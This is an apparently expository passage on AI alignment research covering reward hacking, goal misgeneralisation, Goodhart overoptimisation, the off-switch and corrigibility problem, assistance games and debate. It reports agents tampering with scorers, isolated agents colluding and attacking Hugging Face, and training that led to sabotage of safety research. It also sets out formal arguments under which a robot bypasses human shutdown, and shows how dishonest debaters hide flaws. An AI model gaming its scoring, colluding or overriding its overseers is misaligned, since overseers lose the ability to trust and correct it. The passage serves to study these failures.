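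This shows that reward doesn't automatically become a goal, but it still might. If the AI happens to press the button during training, the same formula makes the AI more likely to press it again. A network that aims at reward will also score at least as well in training as one that aims at tidy rooms, and better wherever the reward is flawed.

An online exchange about Cohen and colleagues' paper was about the same point. A defender argued that an agent's deeper motives don't matter. If the agent adjusts its idea of success to fit the rewards it receives and then pursues success, the paper's argument applies, just as we can predict that Edward Snowden would be arrested if he tried to enter the White House, whatever his reason for going. A critic replied that somebody playing a video game may understand how to hack the score but not want a score obtained that way. The critic seems right, because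 a reward-maximiser in that player's position would hack the score. The defender conceded that the paper hadn't made it clear that its first assumption covers the origin of the reward.

There is experimental evidence of goal misgeneralisation, in which a network learns a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues ran the CoinRun test mentioned earlier, moving the coin only after training. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agents collected far more than they could use.

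These agents were not pursuing reward, which supports Turner's view. But they were small networks with no representation of being in training, so they could hardly have pursued reward for its own sake. Levine thinks a mismatch between reward and goal is especially likely when agents are used in conditions unlike their training, and says a theory that could predict an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance.

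### Reward hacking in language models

Language models understand what a score is. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, and there have been many examples since 2025. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that some models interfered with the code that timed or scored their programs instead of writing better programs. When METR asked one of these models whether its behaviour was what the user wanted, it answered no, so it wasn't simply confused about its instructions.

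Later that year, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the researchers repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear. The same reward for the same kind of action had very different effects, depending on how the model was likely to interpret the action. This fits Turner's account much better than a model of a reward-maximising agent.

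In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI was testing its agents on computer security tasks, some of which it had accidentally made impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and many worked together to fool the automated scorer. They could already produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

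This looks a lot like the agent with the card. The agents put great effort into the process that assigned their scores, and ran experiments to find out how it worked. But some ran tests that risked failing their own task to get information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own reward would not have done. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected the research to be useful and tended to want to help their peers.

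The self-sacrifice is weaker evidence against reward maximisation than it sounds, because agents recruiting others often chose ones with little left to lose. A better reason for doubt is that this was an evaluation, where presumably no score would have changed any network, so there was no training reward to win. The agents seem to have learned to pursue a passing grade, and kept pursuing it when it brought them no reward. If so, Turner is right that training doesn't make reward itself the goal, but the goal these agents learned was close enough to produce much of the behaviour that Cohen and colleagues feared.

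Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and did not investigate the earlier training. An agent's written reasoning also may not reveal its real motives. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it. Such an investigation would test Turner's account far more directly than another attack would.

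### Goodhart's law and a curve that fitted

A less ambitious question is how much harm an imperfect measure does as a system gets better at satisfying it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, if a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, some will start hanging up on difficult customers.

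The adage doesn't specify how quickly a measure becomes unreliable when it is optimised. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for the reward models used in training language models. Because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then used the smaller models to select answers and checked the true reward of those answers.

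One method was best-of-*n* selection, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest. A larger *n* means stronger selection. Gao and colleagues measured the effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the selected answers are under the new policy than under the old one. For best-of-*n* it is about log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 5.9 when *n* is 1,000. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the true reward *R* closely followed the curve

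*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model.

With the illustrative values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the true reward rises to 2.5 at *d* = 5, then falls to zero at *d* = 10. At that point the selected answers are no better than the original model's, although the smaller reward model may rate them very highly. Reaching *d* = 5 by best-of-*n* would take about 200 billion answers to each question, and the experiments stopped at about *d* = 3.2.

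Noise alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the measured score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. An answer that scores 4 then has an expected true reward of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected true reward of 3. Both scores overstate the true reward, but the answer with the higher score is still better on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the data, so the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer improves them.

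Gao and colleagues chose the curve because it fitted results for up to 1,000 answers, rather than deriving it from a theory. They then used it to predict results for up to 60,000 before running that experiment, and the prediction was accurate. They also found that *a* and *b* changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and that larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. Reinforcement learning needed a different formula, *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), and moved much further from the starting model for the same gain, so one can't use *d* to compare the two methods.

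*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that since 2022 other researchers have found the same rise and fall in training methods that have no separate reward model. Combining several reward models reduces the problem. Theorists have also shown that, apart from trivial cases, a measure is completely safe to optimise only if it meets the demanding condition of ranking all policies in the same order as the true reward.

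Aouad and colleagues also supplied some of the missing theory. They modelled the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If people compare *M* pairs of answers, and a fraction *p* of all answers is relevant to a given question, they proved that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{*d*², log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

With plenty of data, the limit is proportional to *d*, like the first part of the 2022 curve. With little data, the number of comparisons sets the limit, which rises very slowly as comparisons are added. If *p* is 1, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by just over a third. In experiments over this range, with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, the best achievable reward closely followed the predicted square root of log *M*. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well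 for the smallest reward model, but clearly worse for the larger ones.

The new theory explains the rise and the ceiling better than the fall. In the theory, the ideal reward model estimates each answer's true reward as well as the data allow, and selecting harder on that estimate never reduces the expected true reward. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, and the theory doesn't predict by how much. Both sets of experiments also used a model in place of people, so they leave out cases where people themselves approve of the wrong answer.

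Neither study covers a system that deliberately manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues said their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents were capable enough to try, so using the curves to predict what such agents will do would be unwise.

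## The off-switch game as a model of deference to humans

If nobody can write down a perfect measure of what people want, people need to be able to correct a machine that is pursuing the wrong thing. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to design an agent that would let them. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason not to. Suppose it maximises some utility function *U* and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one. Changing to the intended goal still looks like a bad idea by the standards of *U*. Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite this incentive, and they studied the crudest form of correction, a shutdown button. They wanted an agent that would:

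- shut down when somebody presses the button
- have no incentive to prevent the press
- have no incentive to cause the press
- build other machines only if those machines also obey shutdown commands
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

A simple design gives the agent points for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and points for shutting down if somebody does. If the work is worth 10 points and shutting down is worth 4, the agent gains by hiding the button. If shutting down is worth 15, the agent gains by getting somebody to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting the value at exactly 10 removes both incentives, but if the agent then finds a way to earn 12 from its work, it gains by hiding the button again.

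A method called utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong of Oxford proposed, adjusts the payment automatically. If somebody presses the button after the agent has taken action *a*, the agent gets its shutdown score plus

*f*(*a*) = E[normal score | no press, *a*] − E[shutdown score | press, *a*].

The agent then expects the same total utility whether or not anybody presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. Unfortunately, it also won't give up any to keep the button working. If it writes software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey shutdown commands takes a minute longer, it will skip that step.

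The agent may also try to manage the news by having the button pressed when the news is bad. Suppose its normal goal gives it 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10, and the compensation for a press rises to match. The agent therefore builds the arm, which shuts it down half the time.

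Soares and colleagues did not think penalties for deception would help, because the agent would look for ways to influence its programmers that fell outside the definition of deception. They concluded that nobody yet knew how to meet all five requirements. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley made the difficulty more precise with three theorems. They suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocent will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when this means giving up something else they value.

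### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changes the agent's goal instead of adjusting its rewards. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch the robot off.

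Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting immediately is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she always knows what is good for her, she will allow the action when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −20, so deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. This is 2 more than acting immediately, because deferring removes a 10% chance of losing 20.

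Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this result is general. If the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds because the person's decision depends on the action's value. If the switch instead turned the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 3.5, and the robot should act at once.

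People also make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.9 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20*e* = 9 − 11*e*.

This is less than 7 when *e* is above 2/11, or about 0.18, so the robot should then bypass her. Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed that case. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of deferring is

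Δ = *σ*²*k* − |*μ*|*c*.

Here *k* is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is less certain of the action's value and when her decisions follow that value more closely.

Sometimes we don't want a machine to defer. For example, a car driving a toddler to nursery should not let her switch it off. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it then couldn't choose useful actions to propose.

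### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), which depends on the state, the person's action, the machine's action and a parameter *θ* that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows *θ*. The machine starts with a prior over *θ* and learns more by watching what the person does.

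This framework comes largely from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from her behaviour, assuming she acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, she may do better by teaching the machine. For example, she might place one brick slowly and exactly where it belongs so that the machine will place the next hundred correctly.

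Once we fix the person's policy, the problem becomes a Markov decision process in which the machine cannot see one part of the state, *θ*. Exact solutions are usually far too slow to compute, although *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which a person's first action can reveal the goal.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of both 2016 papers, made assistance games the basis of his proposal for "provably beneficial" AI. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the three principles behind it: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Russell considers the off switch the core of the control problem, so the theorem about deferring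 is important to his case.

### When the robot stops listening

The theorem assumes that the robot's uncertainty covers whatever might be wrong with it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example where it doesn't. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the owner knows which. But in one game in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It takes the risky action whatever the owner tells it, because even the lower value is better than 1. The owner loses 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average. She can never gain more than 2 in a game, so she would do better not to use the robot.

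An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The robot treats the human's shutdown order as evidence about whether continuing is worth 2 or 54, both more than the 0 it would get for shutting down. If the programmers instead hard-wire the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which earns her 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will still bypass the switch if it can find a way to.

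Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same problem. If the robot in the earlier example assigns zero probability to the action being harmful, no order to stop will change that belief. The robot's model of how people behave can also be wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that inferences about what people want are highly sensitive to many plausible errors in this model.

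Even a robot with a reasonable prior has less reason to defer as it learns. Suppose it has watched its owner for a year and now thinks the chance of harm is 1% instead of 10%. Acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, where *e* is her error rate, so the robot should bypass her if she errs more than about 2% of the time, compared with 18% before. This is fine if it has learned correctly, but if it has become confident of something false, it will ignore her when she most needs to correct it.

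Soares and colleagues had already rejected uncertainty as a solution for a similar reason. They imagined programmers who build an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to be able to complain if it goes wrong. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. It is uncertain about the facts that its goal depends on, but not about whether the programmers defined the goal correctly.

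Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot has other ways to learn, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even a small chance of human error can make deferring the worse choice. He adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right, and 40.5 − 41*ε* if it is misleading with probability *ε*. Rob should therefore book without asking if *ε* is above about 1.2%. Alice might mislead Rob because the line is bad, because she is lying, or because she doesn't know what she wants.

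Rob would rather not ask because deferring means it has to do what Alice says. If it only had to listen, asking could not leave it worse off, because it could ignore her answer. In that case, with *ε* at 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said.

Neth also doubts that an AI would always want the information. The theorem that free information never makes an expected utility maximiser worse off on average assumes that the agent is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Correct updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated agent would know that it might fail. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case also sometimes avoid information, because it might mislead them. These are real gaps in the proof, but misleading answers seem a more serious problem in practice because people often give them.

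*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that it can be optimal for an assistant to sometimes act without asking, even when both it and the user are rational. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. It knows which version of the operating system the code suits, but only the user knows which version she has. If the assistant always asks, a user with the older version does best to refuse every time, because the code might be for the newer version and crash her computer. She therefore also refuses code that would have worked.

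### What defenders can say

Defenders can accept most of this and still deny that a machine should always defer. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in 2017 that when people are not perfectly rational, a machine that works out what they want can serve them better than one that follows every order. In the first example, a robot whose owner errs 30% of the time earns 5.7 points by deferring and 7 by acting, so the owner would lose 1.3 points each time she insisted on obedience.

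This is a good answer when the robot's beliefs are accurate. Neth replies that the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

Milli and colleagues also suggested having the robot obey every order for a trial period while it tests whether its model predicts those orders. If the model fails the test, the robot keeps obeying. Carey objects that this test can miss errors in how the robot sees the world. A robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one may predict every order perfectly and still do the wrong thing after the trial.

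A more modest defence is that uncertainty is necessary for deference, even if it isn't sufficient. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a version of this for people with limited rationality, and concludes that developers should avoid machine learning models that don't account for their own uncertainty. I think this is the most defensible lesson of the game. Neth accepts the broad idea of teaching machines what we want as we go along. Carey thinks an assistance game could include a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the program is wrong.

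But *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original result applies only to an agent that is already trying to satisfy a person's preferences. Nobody knows how to make sure a trained network has that goal, and the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin show how training can produce a different goal.

### A test in Minecraft

For years, researchers had solved only toy assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an AI assistant build a house together in the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change.

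A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed almost completely. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do very little. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by separating prediction from action. Their network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to compare possible plans.

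Training the assistant also required a simulated person. Models that assumed people build efficiently predicted real players badly, and models that only imitated people built too slowly. The researchers combined the two approaches, using recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. With this partner, the assistant built about 26% of each house and reduced the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%.

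Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with it than when building alone. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the rest, so it treated a correction as evidence about what the player wanted, much as it should under the theory.

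This is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful assistants in a fairly complicated setting. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because the assistant had no off switch to disable. The experiment also doesn't address Carey's main objection, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, which made the assistant's prior about right. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare the assistant with one trained by full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they thought would be hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft.

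### Influence on language models

There is little public evidence that assistance games have changed how companies train the language models they release, though companies don't publish everything they do. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) formulates the training task without a second player who has a hidden goal, and the training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) still relies on a learned reward model.

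Uncertainty about its reward affects an agent's behaviour only if the agent can learn more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that can't learn anything further about its reward behaves exactly as if the average of the possible rewards were the true one. A language model trained to score well on its next answer gains little from asking what the user meant. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training it over whole conversations instead. A simulated user would have a task hidden from the language model, and a separate model would judge whether the task was complete. In 2025 this was still a plan for future work.

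Researchers have since begun to try related ideas. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game in which reading a question, answering it and receiving the wrong help all burden the user. The tests deliberately give the assistant an imperfect model of the simulated user, which makes them fairer than tests with a perfect model. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) does not try to infer a goal. Its coding assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer.

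## Debate as a formal model of oversight

In the off-switch game, a person's decision is useful to the robot only if she can tell a good action from a bad one, and for some tasks nobody can. A layman can't judge a machine-written proof thousands of pages long, and the machine's own explanation is little help if training rewards the machine for sounding convincing. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving the judge a second machine that gains by exposing the first one's mistakes.

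Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum. The debaters choose their own answers, so they may defend the same one. Developers would train a model by having it debate copies of itself, and could afterwards use its opening answer without holding a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues thought only experiments could confirm this claim for any particular setting.

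Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. The debate follows only the line of argument the debaters choose, instead of comparing every destination on every consideration.

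### A quick judge and a very large tree

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how much a judge could learn from a debate. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many there are below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The judge can check whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to check them all. Alice has to say how many of her seven are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong. They divide that half in the same way, and continue until one number is left for the judge to check.

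| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have hidden the false prime elsewhere, but if a total is false, the count for at least one of its halves must be false too, so Bob can always pick a false count. If she had said six and told the truth throughout, Bob could not have won. Bob's possible choices form a tree with 16 endpoints, and the judge inspects only one of them. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the game takes 100 rounds, whereas testing every number would take about 10³⁰ checks.

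The general theorem compares two classes of questions. NP contains the questions for which a judge can quickly confirm a "yes" when given the right evidence. For example, the factors of a large number are hard to find, but a judge can check them easily by multiplying them together. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. Here "quick" and "moderate" mean that the time or memory needed is at most some fixed power of the question's length. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

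With only one debater, the judge can confirm answers to NP questions. If an opponent can reply once, the judge can decide whether the first debater has an argument that no reply can refute, which is probably a harder question. Each further round extends this pattern. By a textbook result, any PSPACE question can be rewritten in the form "Is there a first statement such that, whatever the reply, there is a second statement such that, whatever the reply … a quick check succeeds?" This is the same as asking whether the first debater can win a debate. So for every PSPACE question there is a quick judge for whom perfect play by both debaters produces the right answer.

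The proof idealises everyone involved. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob knows the true count in every range, however large. It also assumes that they play perfectly, whereas real debaters would have whatever habits training gave them. Resolution points out that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach its safe equilibria, even if they exist.

The model also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. High average accuracy may not be enough, because debaters can steer towards his errors. Suppose he correctly judges whether each number below 100 is prime, except for 91 (7 × 13), which he thinks is prime. He is 99% accurate, but Alice can always win by claiming that there is one more prime than there really is and giving 91 as the extra one. Irving and colleagues worried about a similar problem in people, who tend to accept an argument when they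 already believe its conclusion. They thought debate would work above some level of judging ability, but did not know whether people reach it. They also called the complexity results "analogies only", since nobody expects to train a network that can answer every PSPACE question.

### Physics problems and dishonest debaters

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles. *Writeup* describes debates in which two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who didn't, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. In a typical problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The correct answer is that it stays the same. The team wanted judges to choose correctly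 more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. A smaller benefit, even if statistically significant, would not have been enough, because the team was looking for a systematic advantage for honesty, as in the theorem.

Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team therefore kept looking for ways a dishonest debater could win, and changed the rules to stop each one.

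- Evasion. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or kept repeating their best point. Under the new rules, each debater had to break an argument into separate claims. The debate then continued about one claim only, and whoever won the last and narrowest round won the whole debate.
- Ambiguity. A debater could say something vague and decide later what it had meant. The team let the opponent cross-examine a copy of the debater from the moment of the original statement, which did not know how the debate had gone since. With people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could play the copy.
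- Misleading framing. A debater could make several true claims that together suggested something false. The new rules let the opponent debate which answer the claims really supported.
- Overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team switched to a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes so heavily that an honest probability earns the best average score.

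The work on ambiguity also led to a theoretical result. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends the theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long.

### An error that neither debater can find

No change of rules fixed the next problem. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false, so there had to be an error somewhere, but could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. Geoffrey Irving, who had hired Barnes, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the dishonest debater would then reply that an opponent who really knew of a flaw would be able to point it out.

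Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and they give a recipe in formal logic, which one can simplify slightly. Suppose the liar wants to defend a false claim *Q*. He picks some unrelated statement *B* that neither debater can check and that is as likely to be true as false. He then makes two claims:

1. Either *B* is false or *Q* is true.
2. Either *B* is true or *Q* is true.

Together these imply *Q*. Since *Q* is false, exactly one of them is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing *B*. The liar defends each claim the same way, using a new unknown statement each time. A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. As far as anyone can tell, each has a 99.9% chance of being true, and a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding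 the false one.

A judge would probably distrust such an argument, but the physics arguments were more natural. The liar chose a relevant claim that would be true if his answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if his answer was wrong. He argued that the claim supported his answer, then repeated the process. He soon had either a true claim to defend or many plausible false ones to build on. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct arguments of this kind for all the physics problems they had been studying.

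Rejecting every long argument would not solve the problem, because honest arguments were long too. The researchers wrote out two of them, and each had more than 20 steps before it was half complete. For many of those steps, a single error would have ruined the whole argument. A liar could therefore claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as an honest debater would claim about an obfuscated one. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checked would be correct.

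One reader of the post suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. One reply called this the obvious next step, but pointed out that the honest debater's reasons may be hard to justify to a layman. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy without being able to prove it. Debate checks arguments step by step, and experts often know things from experience that they could not derive that way for an outsider.

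Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and all the problems came from one subject, physics. The result is still quite convincing as a counterexample, because the dishonest strategy is simple and the experimenters wanted debate to work.

### Why the theorem hid it

In the prime-counting game, Bob could always pick a false half because he knew every count. Suppose instead that he knows only that Alice's total is wrong, perhaps because a reliable source told him the right one. He then can't tell which half contains the lie, so he has to guess. If he guesses wrong even once, the judge checks a true claim and Alice wins. With 100 rounds, Bob's chance of guessing right every time is negligible.

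The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore find any error. Nobody expected that of real debaters, but Barnes and Christiano explain that they had hoped a good debater's concepts would let it find its way through an enormous argument without examining every part. In the physics debates, the honest debater's concepts were good enough to get the right answer but not to find the flaw in someone else's strangely built argument for the wrong one.

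The result is much weaker if the debaters can do only a moderate amount of computation. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can then trust debate only for questions in a class called MA, which are roughly those for which a debater can write out a complete proof that a quick judge can check with the help of some random choices. MA includes NP but is probably much smaller than PSPACE. Debate could still help with arguments too long for an unaided person, as long as the machines can write them out.

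Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail where perfect play was computationally infeasible. The experiments showed that a person arguing in ordinary language could create such cases deliberately and quite easily. This would have been hard to learn from the theorem, but the theorem helped explain the failure because it showed exactly which assumption the human debaters had violated.

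### Debaters with limited computing power

Theorists responded by including the debaters' limits in the model. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computation, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later explanation of this work, illustrates it with a researcher who asks an AI system to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review requires more human judgements, such as whether a study has clear methodological flaws, than anyone has time to make.

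The protocol has three steps.

1. The first debater writes out the whole review, including a prediction of what a person would say at every point that needs a judgement.
2. The second debater picks one step and says it is wrong.
3. A person checks that step. If it is correct, the first debater wins, and otherwise the second does.

An honest second debater can find any error by repeating the work. An honest first debater needs only slightly more computation than the review itself, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the review is. A more elaborate version allows for judgements on which people differ. The first debater predicts the probability that a person would say yes, and the two debaters jointly toss a coin weighted by that probability to choose the answer. The 2018 argument about simulating long processes worked only when every step had a single definite result.

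The new assumption in the 2023 theorem is that the honest debater can write out the entire computation in steps that people can judge. A capable AI system may instead reach its answer through shortcuts that nobody else can follow. Suppose it needs 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes 1,000 more. Writing everything out would take a million steps. The debater could write out only its own 1,000 steps and explain the one its opponent picks, for a total of 2,000, but the system may not know whether each of its own steps is correct. The liar can then make an obfuscated argument by hiding one false step where neither debater can find it. The theorem avoids this problem by covering only computations short enough to write out in full.

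In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which no longer requires the honest side to find the error. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator says how likely each one is. The prover then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim. For the 1,024 claims above, the estimator can give each a probability of 99.9%. Even if the claims were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 36%, so the estimator can reject the conclusion without knowing where the flaw is. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it has no good way to challenge any of the estimates.

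An honest prover can run into trouble when all 1,024 claims are true but the estimator still gives each 99.9%, because showing that one of them deserves 100% gains the prover almost nothing. The theorem therefore assumes stability, which means that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. Under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. This is progress because the liar's trick no longer makes the judge accept false claims. However, some true claims may have no argument stable enough to win. This may rule out long mathematical proofs, which one wrong step can ruin. Barnes and Christiano had already suggested that one can trust a large argument if overturning it would take many errors, and the stability assumption makes a similar idea exact. The theorem shows only that a good strategy for the estimator exists, not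 that training would find it.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many parts of a debate the judge has to read. It proves that for any question debate can settle, this number grows only logarithmically with the question's length, so squaring the length about doubles the reading. This is encouraging because human attention is limited. But the result covers everything in PSPACE, so the debaters again need to be far more powerful than any real system, and obfuscated arguments remain a problem for weaker debaters.

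### Experiments with language models

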